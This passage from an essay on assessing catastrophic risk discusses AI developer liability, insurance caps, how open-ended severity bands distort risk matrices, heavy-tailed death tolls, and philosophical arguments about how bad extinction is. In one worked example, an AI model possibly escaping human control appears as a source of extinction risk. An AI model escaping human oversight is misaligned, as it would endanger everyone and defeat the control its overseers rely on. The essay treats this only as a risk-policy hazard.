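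Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large, uninsurable risk. Weil concedes this and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accidents also reduce the large risk. Courts would then have to judge which precautions do both.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that damages awarded after small accidents could make developers invest enough in safety. Suitable accidents may be hard to find, estimates by judges and juries would vary widely, and developers might decide that good lawyers are a better investment. Such damages would also be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process.

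Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee before each training run, based on the estimated risk of disaster. If the fee equalled the full expected harm, a measure that cut the chance of a $50 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save the developer $50 billion, which is also the measure's value to society. The judgment-proof problem would disappear as long as the developer could pay. A project with a 1% chance of such a disaster would face a $500 billion fee and probably never start. By Shavell's reasoning, a project that can't cover its expected harm shouldn't go ahead.

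The difficulty is setting the fee. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, an expert who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee. He acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. A government agency would also have to put a value on each disaster, which it couldn't do with a scale that gives bankruptcy and extinction the same rating.

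For existential risks, the scheme would work as a tax, not as insurance. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof in this case, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Liability insurance replaces a possible future loss with a premium paid now. But a firm that couldn't pay all the damages it might owe has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses that victims would otherwise bear. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but weakens the incentive for care when they can't.

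Nuclear power is the usual model for AI liability. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident's cost, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the industry's liability as capped at the maximum insurance it can get. The statute therefore sets the severity ceiling. In a $50 trillion disaster, the insurers and the industry together would cover less than 0.03% of the harm.

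Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would give AI developers similar treatment, with strict liability for catastrophic accidents, compulsory insurance and a cap on liability. He reasons that liability already stops at a firm's solvency, so a cap well above that point would improve on the current situation. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce companies' activity without making them more careful. That figure may need to rise as the industry grows, because a $200 billion cap would reduce the most that a firm worth $500 billion could lose.

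Insurers can also cover only limited losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the conditions for insuring anything, which rules out a top band with no upper limit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion. The whole American property and casualty insurance industry has a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, a forty-fifth of the harm in the example. Trout hopes insurers would reduce existential risk indirectly, by making developers guard against smaller catastrophes with the same causes.

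The nuclear comparison has other weak points. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity requires. The government also set Price-Anderson fees crudely, based on a plant's maximum power, so running a plant more safely did not lower its operator's fee.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, also came to doubt that judgment-proofness is the industry's main problem. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would almost certainly survive a $20 billion liability, while several start-ups might fail, with Anthropic a possible exception. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic now has about $131 billion on hand. Trout now puts more weight on the race for market share and on overconfident founders. The evidence supports him for a $20 billion liability, but every one of these companies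 would be judgment-proof against $50 trillion in damages, of which Anthropic's cash would cover about a quarter of one per cent.

### Owners would die too

Shavell's formula counts only money, but extinction would also kill an AI company's owners, managers and staff. Trout similarly criticises the standard model for ignoring future profits and everything people value besides money.

The size of a company's private stake in avoiding extinction depends on which losses it counts. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion, and its staff and their families number 25,000. If they value each of their own lives at $20 million, the rate implied by California's SB 53, their lives add another $500 billion, which doubles the private stake to $1 trillion. At the same rate, the lives of all humanity are worth $166 quadrillion, about 166,000 times as much. Counting the lives of staff and their families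 gives the company a strong reason to avoid extinction, but that reason is still far too weak unless its leaders also care about strangers. Many of them surely do, but the severity scale doesn't include that concern.

A person's own death also limits how much they can personally lose. An executive who would die in a pandemic that killed ten million people would lose the same life in one that killed everyone. Self-interest also gives owners no reason to prevent catastrophes they expect to survive, or a dictatorship from which they might profit.

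Competition weakens the motive further. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Anthropic continues to build AI. This is consistent if rivals would build it anyway, and less safely. But in that case the risk of dying gives a leader little extra reason to stop, because stopping might not prevent their death.

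### Counting harm to the public

Some companies rate harm to outsiders separately. Cenosco's handbook, for example, has scales for health and safety, the environment and money. An accident that kills many people can then reach the top band even if it costs the company almost nothing. Separate scales fix the problem of counting only the company's own losses, but they don't raise the maximum severity, because they usually end at the same level as the financial scale.

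A company can also widen its objectives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' interests against the "long-term benefit of humanity", as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. Under ISO 31000's definitions, harm to humanity is then a consequence for the company, and bankruptcy is no longer the worst outcome it can record. However, the duty to balance these interests doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's reports on its public benefit describe effort more than results.

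Regulators can impose a scale from outside. A company that must take certain precautions before it may operate has to pay for them however little it stands to lose, and in Shavell's analysis this directly addresses the problem of companies taking too little care. But the regulator must know which precautions to require, and a company that complies still pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may take on too many dangerous projects. For this reason Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

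Shavell considers two other ways to discipline a firm that can't pay. A minimum-asset rule would keep out undercapitalised firms, but it would also exclude some that could afford the expected harm, and no firm has $50 trillion in assets. The threat of prison gives managers something to lose besides money, but only if a court survives to convict them. Safety rules that apply before a project starts don't depend on anyone surviving it, but a regulator deciding how strict to make them still needs to distinguish a harm that would bankrupt the developer from one that would kill everybody.

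## What an open top band does to a ranking

A risk matrix can rank a chemical leak that might kill 900 people above a hazard that might kill everyone, even if the second has 92,000 times as many expected deaths (the probability of an event multiplied by its death toll). How often such errors happen depends on where the top band begins and on how quickly probabilities fall as death tolls rise.

### Cox's results

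In his 2008 critique of risk matrices, Cox described range compression and also found that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the blog Eight to Late that explains the proofs, lists the assumptions. The size of a risk is its probability times its severity, and both run from 0 to 1. The results about randomly chosen hazards also assume that every combination of probability and severity is equally likely.

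The simplest case is a matrix with two likelihood levels and two severity levels, each scale divided at 0.5. A hazard in the high-high cell has a risk of at least 0.25, and one in the low-low cell has a risk of at most 0.25, so the matrix always puts such a pair in the right order. Only one random pair in eight has one hazard in each of these cells. The matrix ties all other pairs or could put them in the wrong order. Cox says that typical matrices reliably order less than 10% of pairs.

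These percentages don't apply to death tolls. If tolls were spread evenly between zero and 8.3 billion, only about one hazard in eight million would kill fewer than 1,000 people, and nearly every hazard would fall in the top band.

Cox's rules for colouring a risk matrix require every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green one. They also require that a small change in a risk not move it straight from green to red, and that equal risks have the same colour as far as a grid allows. Cox proved from these rules that the whole bottom row must be green, including the corner for the rarest and most severe events. This makes sense if severity cannot exceed 1, because a very low probability then guarantees a small risk.

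An open top severity band can make a risk matrix rank smaller risks above larger ones. If the band covers everything above 1,000 deaths, the cell for the highest severity and lowest likelihood could contain both a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,001 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. If that cell is green, the extinction risk ranks below red risks that are far smaller. If it is red, the 1,001-death risk ranks above green risks that are larger. If it is yellow, the extinction risk can still rank below many red risks that are much smaller.

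### An example from oil drilling

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that recommended risk matrices and showed them in use. None of the matrices had an upper limit on severity. In eight of the papers, the colours allowed a yellow cell to have a larger expected loss than any red one. In their example, the "catastrophic" band begins at $20 million. A 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow, even though its expected loss ($12.5 million) is larger than that of a 45% chance of losing $25 million ($11.25 million), which is red.

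They also reworked a published assessment of a drilling hazard, a loss of fluid in part of a well, with three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1 million to $5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problems | 10% | $5 million to $20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | $2.5 million |

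The blowout ranks last by score and first by expected loss. The last column uses a middle value for each range. The blowout's range has no upper limit, so Thomas and colleagues had to assume one of $80 million to calculate its middle value. BP lost about $50 billion after the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. A loss that size would raise the expected loss to $2.5 billion but leave the score at 12.

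Five of the 30 papers number their levels in reverse, so 1 is the worst level and the lowest product has the highest priority. For the same well, the blowout then scores 5 and moves from last place to first.

Thomas and colleagues measured the distortion with a "lie factor", which divides the proportional change in the real quantity by the proportional change in the score. Between the drilling matrix's "moderate" and "major" levels, the factor is 11.4. For an open top band it is infinite, so they left that band out. Even with the top band excluded, the average factor for severity in one paper was 745.

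### When a ceiling reverses the order

To separate the effect of the severity ceiling from the other faults of a matrix, suppose assessors know each hazard's probability $p$ and death toll $S$ exactly, but count no more than $K$ deaths. They record a risk of

$$r = p \times \min(S, K).$$

If hazards A and B both exceed the ceiling, their recorded risks are $p_A K$ and $p_B K$. The $K$ cancels out of the comparison, and the ranking depends on probability alone. By expected deaths, however, B is the larger risk if $p_B S_B > p_A S_A$. The recorded order is therefore wrong whenever

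$$1 < \frac{p_A}{p_B} < \frac{S_B}{S_A}.$$

That is, A is more likely than B, but B is worse by a larger factor.

A hazard below the ceiling can also outrank a larger one above it. If only B exceeds the ceiling, the condition becomes

$$\frac{K}{S_A} < \frac{p_A}{p_B} < \frac{S_B}{S_A}.$$

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* gives an example of oil leaks rated on a scale whose top level is "more than 10 litres". A car leaks half a litre every week, or 26 litres a year (the paper puts it at about 100). A plane leaks 100 litres every six months, or 200 litres a year. If each leak counts for at most 10 litres, the plane's recorded total is only 20 litres a year, so the car appears to be the worse polluter.

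The error can only be as large as the width of the top band, which is its highest death toll divided by its lowest. If A and B are both in that band and A is slightly more likely, A ranks first even if B's expected deaths are higher by almost that factor. The factor is 8.3 million for a band that begins at 1,000 deaths, compared with 8,300 for the scale that Saeri and colleagues used.

Such errors can also be common. Suppose the probabilities of top-band hazards range over four orders of magnitude and their death tolls over the whole band, both spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and independent of each other. A ranking by probability then puts about a third of all pairs in the wrong order if the band begins at 1,000 deaths, and a quarter if it begins at a million, compared with half for a random ranking. If the band spanned only a factor of ten, the share would fall to about 8%.

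### Four hazards in one matrix

The next example uses a full matrix with five likelihood levels: under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and over 25%. The top severity level covers anything over 1,000 deaths, and the level below it covers 100 to 1,000. The four hazards and their probabilities over the next decade are invented.

| Hazard | Probability | Deaths | Likelihood × severity | Score | Expected deaths |
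|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cyberattack on hospitals | 10% | 2,000 | 4 × 5 | 20 | 200 |
| D. Chemical leak | 10% | 900 | 4 × 4 | 16 | 90 |
| B. Pandemic | 0.5% | 5 million | 2 × 5 | 10 | 25,000 |
| C. Human extinction | 0.1% | 8.3 billion | 1 × 5 | 5 | 8.3 million |

Extinction accounts for 99.7% of the expected deaths but has the lowest score, 5. A trivial harm with a probability over 25% would get the same score. The cyberattack is 20 times as likely as the pandemic, but the pandemic would kill 2,500 times as many people, so the pair meets the reversal condition. The chemical leak outranks both the pandemic and extinction, although it is below the top band.

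A different scoring rule wouldn't put extinction first. Adding the levels instead of multiplying them gives 9, 8, 7 and 6, which keeps the same order. Numbering the levels downwards, as in the five oil papers, ties the pandemic with the chemical leak but leaves extinction last. The cyberattack, the pandemic and extinction share a severity level, so any rule that uses only the likelihood and severity levels and rates more likely events higher must rank them in that order. Finer likelihood levels wouldn't help either, because the missing information is about severity.

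The cyberattack should rank above extinction only if the probability of extinction is below one in 41.5 million, which would mean the 0.1% estimate is more than 41,500 times too high.

### What counts as progress

An organisation that judges its safety work by the matrix may also choose the wrong projects. Suppose one project, perhaps food stocks and shelters, would reduce the toll in the extinction scenario from 8.3 billion deaths to 800 million. Humanity would survive, and the project would prevent 7.5 million expected deaths, but the hazard would stay in the same cell with a score of 5. A second project would reduce the probability of the cyberattack from 10% to 4%. It would prevent 120 expected deaths, and the score would fall from 20 to 15. A manager who has to show progress on the heat map will choose the second project, although the first prevents 62,500 times as many expected deaths.

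Reducing the probability of extinction doesn't change the hazard's rank either. A fall from 0.1% to 0.01% would prevent about 7.5 million expected deaths, but both probabilities are in the lowest likelihood level.

A change that makes things worse can even lower the matrix's score. Suppose the hospitals replace their separate computer systems with a single one that is harder to break into but that far more patients depend on. The probability of a successful attack falls from 10% to 4%, while the death toll if one succeeds rises from 2,000 to two million. The score drops to 15, even though expected deaths rise from 200 to 80,000.

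Cox concluded that a matrix's categories can't support an effective allocation of resources. One reason, according to Wall (2011) in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, is that a manager with a limited budget needs to know how much each option would reduce the risk and what it would cost, and a hazard's position on the grid gives neither figure.

### When worse events are rarer

The estimate that a ranking gets a third of pairs wrong assumed that probability and severity are independent, but in practice worse events tend to be rarer. Cox showed that in such cases a matrix can be "worse than useless", with more errors than a random ordering. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) gives the relationship behind this result as frequency = $z$ − severity. Suppose $z$ is 0.75 and the matrix divides each axis into two levels at 0.5.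 A hazard with a severity of 0.3 then has a frequency of 0.45, so the matrix rates it low, although its risk (frequency × severity) is 0.135. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 has a frequency of 0.10 and is rated medium, although its risk is only 0.065. When $z$ is 0.75, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

Vatanpour and colleagues then tested the concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions could transmit in Canada. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, though its low category covered a thousandfold range. Errors appeared only after they added invented infections that followed the trend in the data. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, as "medium", but rated a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as "low". They judged the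 practical problem limited and recommended using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

This is reassuring about ordinary matrices, but the test provides little evidence about an open top band. Vatanpour and colleagues gave both infections in their top severity category the same severity, 100,000, so the test did not include any differences in severity within that category.

For hazards above the ceiling, the important question is how steeply probability falls as severity rises. Suppose $p = kS^{-a}$, where $k$ is a constant and $a$ measures the steepness. Expected deaths are then

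$$pS = kS^{1-a}.$$

If $a$ is greater than 1, doubling the death toll more than halves the probability, so the more likely hazard in any pair has more expected deaths, and ranking by probability puts every pair in the right order. If $a$ is less than 1, the same ranking puts every pair in the wrong order. This second case applies to the cyberattack, the pandemic and extinction in the example, because the probability falls only twentyfold as the toll rises from 2,000 to five million, and only fivefold from there to extinction.

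### How heavy the tail is

The same threshold of 1 appears within a single kind of hazard. Pandemics, for instance, come in many sizes, and an entry for "pandemic" in a risk register stands for all of them. Statisticians often describe the largest events with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event above $K$ deaths also exceeds $x$ deaths is

$$P(S > x) = \left(\frac{K}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

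With a tail index $\alpha$ of 2, doubling the toll cuts the chance of an event at least that deadly by 75%, so very large events are extremely rare. With an index of 0.5, the same doubling cuts the chance by only about 30%, and the tail is heavy.

For an index $\alpha$ above 1 and a threshold $K$, the mean toll is $\alpha K/(\alpha - 1)$, which is 2,000 deaths for an index of 2 and a threshold of 1,000. For an index of 1 or less, the mean is infinite unless the distribution is capped. No event can kill more people than exist, so the cap is the world's population, $M$. With this cap, an index of 0.5 and the same threshold, the mean is $\sqrt{KM}$, or about 2.9 million deaths.

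| Tail index | Median toll above 1,000 deaths | Mean toll | Mean divided by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 1,600 | 3,500 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 2.9 million | 2,900 |

If the index is 2, the ceiling matters little. Counting every top-band event as 1,000 deaths understates the average by half, a smaller error than the fivefold range of a likelihood level. If the index is 0.5, the same count understates the average by a factor of 2,900. Only about one top-band event in 1,500 would then kill more than a billion people, but those events would account for 65% of the expected deaths. Raising the band's threshold to a million deaths reduces the error to a factor of 91, provided the tail has the same shape.

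An assessor who rates the typical outcome won't notice the difference between these three cases, because each has a median in the low thousands.

Terrorism appears to be one of the milder cases. Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, report an exponent for deaths that corresponds to a tail index of 1.4. The index is below 1 for many larger hazards. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives exponents that correspond to indices of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, lists earthquakes, pandemics, wars and corporate fraud among the hazards with tails this heavy. The index for corporate fraud is 0.65, so even a company concerned only with its own financial losses can face the problem.

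Past epidemics provide a direct check on the calculation. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC with estimated tolls of more than 1,000 deaths, the same threshold as in the example. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million, so a scale that counted each epidemic as 1,000 deaths would understate the average by a factor of 4,900.

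They also estimated how bad future epidemics could be. A standard fit to the data implies an infinite mean, which is impossible in a finite population. They therefore transformed each toll $y$ with the formula

$$\varphi(y) = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H - y}{H - L}\right),$$

where $L$ is the smallest toll counted and $H$ is the world's population. The formula hardly changes tolls far below $H$ but stretches those near $H$ towards infinity, so the usual methods for unlimited tails apply. The fitted index was about 0.6. Converting the results back gave an average of about seven million deaths, well above the 4.9 million in the record, because the estimate allows for epidemics larger than any that have happened.

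War death tolls follow a similar pattern. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts over two thousand years and finds a true mean at least 1.5 times the mean of the recorded tolls. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the tail index for wars at 0.53, close to the 0.5 in the table.

The estimates for epidemics are less reliable than they look. The standard error that Cirillo and Taleb report implies a 95% range for the index of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, which includes 1. Corral (2020) reanalysed their data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and found that distributions without such heavy tails could explain them equally well. His doubts concern epidemics beyond the historical record, so they don't affect the 4,900-fold error, which comes from the recorded tolls.

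Nobody can fit a tail index to mass-casualty events caused by AI, because there is no historical series of them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, there are signs that the largest possible loss from a single AI incident is rising, and rare, severe events could come to dominate expected losses if little is done to control them. Engineered pandemics would spread by contagion, as natural ones do, so the distribution of their death tolls might have just as heavy a tail.

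Risk models built before a disaster may underestimate the largest losses. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared safety analyses of nuclear power with losses from actual incidents between 1957 and 2011. The analyses predicted a loss distribution with a finite mean, but the recorded losses had a tail index of 1 or less, which implies an infinite mean.

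### If every top-band risk gets the same response

Finer severity levels would change nothing if every risk in the top band triggered the same full response. A fire brigade that sends every engine to any building fire doesn't need to know how large the fire is, as long as it has only one to fight.

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, defends matrices by arguing that all red risks deserve high priority, so it may not matter "whether some are redder than others", or whether a risk is third or fourth on the list. The risk manager is responsible for deciding how to spend money, and should also compare the costs and benefits of each measure.

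This defence works only if the organisation first responds to top-band risks regardless of their likelihood. In many matrices, the response also depends on likelihood. Wall reproduces one from the US Army in which a catastrophic event is red if it is highly likely or almost certain, orange if it is likely or unlikely, and yellow if it should almost never happen. A negligible event that is almost certain is also yellow. In the four-hazard example, extinction scores 5 out of 25 and would never reach Talbot's list of red risks.

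The risks must also not compete for the same money or staff. Suppose a budget could reduce the probability of any one top-band hazard by 30%, or of all three by 10% each. Spending it all on preventing extinction would prevent 2.49 million expected deaths. Splitting it equally would prevent about 830,000, a third as many. Spending it all on the cyberattack, which has the highest score, would prevent 60. An equal split is inefficient but tolerable, while following the scores wastes nearly all of the money. An organisation that can't estimate severity above its ceiling would do better to leave its top-band risks unranked than to rank them by likelihood.

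A third condition is that reducing one top-band risk must not increase another. Suppose a company releases an AI model early so that hospitals can use it to find flaws in their software, and this cuts the probability of the cyberattack from 10% to 4%. The early release also leaves less time to test whether the model can escape human control, which raises the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 0.11%. In expectation, the release prevents 120 deaths and causes 830,000. It still counts as an improvement on the matrix, because the cyberattack's score improves and extinction's score doesn't change.

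OpenAI's rule of halting development at any Critical capability comes close to meeting these conditions, but decisions about which safeguards to fund or how soon to release a model usually don't.

A ceiling would also be harmless if it matched the decision-maker's preferences. Wall argues that no risk assessment is complete without those preferences, and someone could regard every disaster above 1,000 deaths as equally bad. But that person would have no reason to spend anything on reducing a toll from 8.3 billion to 2,000. Using expected deaths also assumes a preference, since it counts each life equally and treats extinction as no worse than its death toll.

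### Very small probabilities

Ranking by expected deaths has its own weakness. A one-in-41.5-million chance of extinction gives the same 200 expected deaths as the cyberattack. Nobody can reliably distinguish that probability from one in a billion, which would give only eight. Anyone who can describe a way for everyone to die could therefore push it to the top of the list, and an organisation might neglect well-understood dangers for speculative ones. Assessors aren't well equipped to resist this. Wall cites research in which people treated probabilities below about 5% as zero.

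A severity ceiling prevents speculative scenarios from dominating the list, but it discards the wrong number. In the extinction example, it drops the death toll, which is certain by definition, and keeps the probability, which is in doubt. It also lowers the pandemic's rank, although several epidemics have each killed more than five million people.

Giving each probability as a range and checking whether the ranking changes would be more direct. If the probability of extinction is between one in a million and one in 100, its expected deaths are between 8,300 and 83 million. Extinction then ranks above the cyberattack, which has 200 expected deaths, throughout the range. Whether it ranks above the pandemic, which has 25,000, remains uncertain, because that requires a probability above about one in 332,000.

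## How much worse extinction is than a mass-casualty event

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a death toll leaves out most of the harm of extinction. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With 8.3 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion, and the second would kill 83 million more. The difference in deaths between peace and the first war is therefore 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was still very much the greater one, but he expected most people to disagree, and psychologists have since tested that guess.

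Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that period were a day, civilisation so far would take up less than half a second. Survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could rebuild and have the remaining time, but extinction would leave nobody to rebuild. Parfit noted that people with different values could agree on this. A utilitarian would regret the lost happiness, while someone who cares little about sums of happiness might regret the lost science, art and progress towards a just world.

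A scale based on deaths cannot show how much worse extinction is than a war that kills 99% of people, however many levels the scale has. Even if each level started at ten times as many deaths as the one before, both events would fall in the highest level.

### Bostrom's separate class

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), put numbers on Parfit's argument. If a billion people can live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for 100 years, the future holds

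$$\frac{10^9 \text{ people} \times 10^9 \text{ years}}{100 \text{ years per life}} = 10^{16} \text{ lives}.$$

This is about 1.2 million times the toll of the 99% war. Bostrom considers the figure conservative because it leaves out people who might live beyond Earth. By this figure, cutting the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that it doesn't matter when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet.

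Bostrom's original classification, in *Existential Risks* (2002), had only personal, local and global scopes, so it did not separate extinction from other deaths on a global scale. Ageing was hard to place, because it will kill everyone now alive but humanity will go on. In *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), Torres suspects that this is why Bostrom later added wider scopes. The 2013 grid has one for harms that last many generations and another for harms that affect all, or almost all, future generations. An existential risk would be "crushing" at that widest scope.

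Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. Humanity might also survive but never develop the technology it could have ("permanent stagnation"), develop it but use it terribly ("flawed realisation"), or use it well at first and then ruin its prospects ("subsequent ruination"). Flawed realisation includes a future in which intelligent machines replace people but have no conscious experience. Bostrom groups all four because each would destroy most of the value the future could have held.

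Other reasons to avoid existential catastrophe don't involve adding up lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project. People may also have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. And since present ideas about what is valuable could be mistaken, Bostrom sees value in keeping humanity able to correct them. None of these reasons provides a number, so they support a separate class better than a position on a numerical scale.

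The factor of 1.2 million also depends on whether survivors recover from the 99% war. Bostrom expects that they would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, and Grey and Segerie cite research that puts the probability of an irrecoverable collapse extremely low. But if that probability were 1%, the expected loss from the war would include 1% of $10^{16}$ lives, or 100 trillion, and extinction would be only about 100 times as bad. In general, if survivors fail to recover with probability $q$, extinction is about $1/q$ times as bad as the war, as long as $q$ is well above one in a million. Someone who values the distant future therefore has a strong reason to worry about mass-casualty events too.

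### The case from people alive today

Preventing such catastrophes can be worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An American alive today therefore has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

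Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below nine billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that reduction, or about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

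The 0.1-point reduction is the least well-supported number. Shulman and Thornley offer no detailed estimate for each measure. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and say the programme would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. But the programme would break even with a reduction of 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the risk they start from. With assumptions they consider more realistic (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits exceed $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

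Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument partly because the appeal to future generations "overshoots". A government that gave those generations full weight might have to build self-sufficient underground colonies and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. Voters would not accept this, but they could accept a policy that mostly benefits themselves, which Shulman and Thornley think would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

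Their calculation gives a good reason to divide an open-ended top band into levels, since a catastrophe that kills five billion people counts five million times as much as an accident that kills 1,000. But it does little to separate extinction from a catastrophe that some people survive. An American's chance of death is at least five-ninths in the five-billion-death catastrophe and 100% in extinction, so the calculation makes extinction at most 1.8 times as bad.

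Discounting would keep the gap between extinction and a mass-casualty event small even if agencies included later generations. In Bostrom's scenario, about ten million people are born each year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a billion years of births count as only about 330 million lives today, which adds 4% to the toll of extinction.

### People who will never exist

Some philosophers reject the larger gap on principle. They argue that a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, even if the child would have been happy, because there is no child to be wronged. If everyone freely made the same decision, humanity would die out without anyone being killed, and it is hard to say who could complain on behalf of the $10^{16}$ people who were never born. On this view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills and those who live through it, so the size of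 the lost future makes no difference.

Parfit's best-known objection to such views concerns people who will exist. Suppose a government chooses a cheap policy that will kill many people in a few centuries over a safer, more expensive one. The choice also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have been born under the safer policy. If their lives are still worth living, the cheap policy hasn't made any of them worse off. A principle that condemns only acts that are worse for someone therefore implies that the policy isn't wrong. Parfit called this the non-identity problem in Part Four of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a later talk, he described the implication as clearly false and defended a "No-Difference View", on which such deaths are just as bad as if the policy had not changed who was born.

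This defeats the simple argument that an act without a victim can't be wrong, but it doesn't show that failing to create happy people is bad. Someone can accept that governments must protect whoever will live in 2300 and still deny that anyone must live then. The opposing view also has an uncomfortable implication. If more happiness is always better, an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Philosophers have not settled the question, and a committee designing a severity scale probably won't settle it either.

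### Thorstad's smaller future

The lost future may also be much smaller than $10^{16}$ lives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but disputes the estimates of how many there will be.

Bostrom's total of $10^{16}$ lives requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is $r$ in every century, the expected number of future centuries is $(1-r)/r$, which is four for a risk of 20%. At a billion lives a century, that gives four billion expected future lives. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving the full billion years, the risk must be less than about two in a million per century. Many people who stress existential risk put this century's risk far higher, at 15% to 20%. Thorstad also cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso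 and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

The table compares the toll of the 99% war with that of extinction, which is the 8.3 billion people killed plus the future lives lost. The last column gives the number of extra levels this difference would justify on a scale where each level is ten times the one before.

| Assumption about the future | Future lives lost | Extinction compared with the 99% war | Extra levels |
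|---|---|---|---|
| Future lives don't count | 0 | 1.01 times as bad | 0 |
| One billion people, 20% risk per century | 4 billion | 1.5 times | 0.2 |
| Falling fertility | 30 billion | 4.7 times | 0.7 |
| One billion people, 1% risk per century | 99 billion | 13 times | 1.1 |
| One billion people, 0.1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 120 times | 2.1 |
| Bostrom's full estimate | $10^{16}$ | 1.2 million times | 6.1 |

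These comparisons assume that survivors of the war soon restore the population. If fertility stays permanently low, they might not, and the war would then prevent nearly as many births as extinction would. Thorstad cites demographic work suggesting that wars and famines could reduce the number of future lives by 1% to 10% as much as extinction would, or more.

In *High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, the same reasoning limits the value of prevention. Let $v$ be the value of one century of human life. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is $v/r$. A measure that cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of getting through by $fr$, so it is worth

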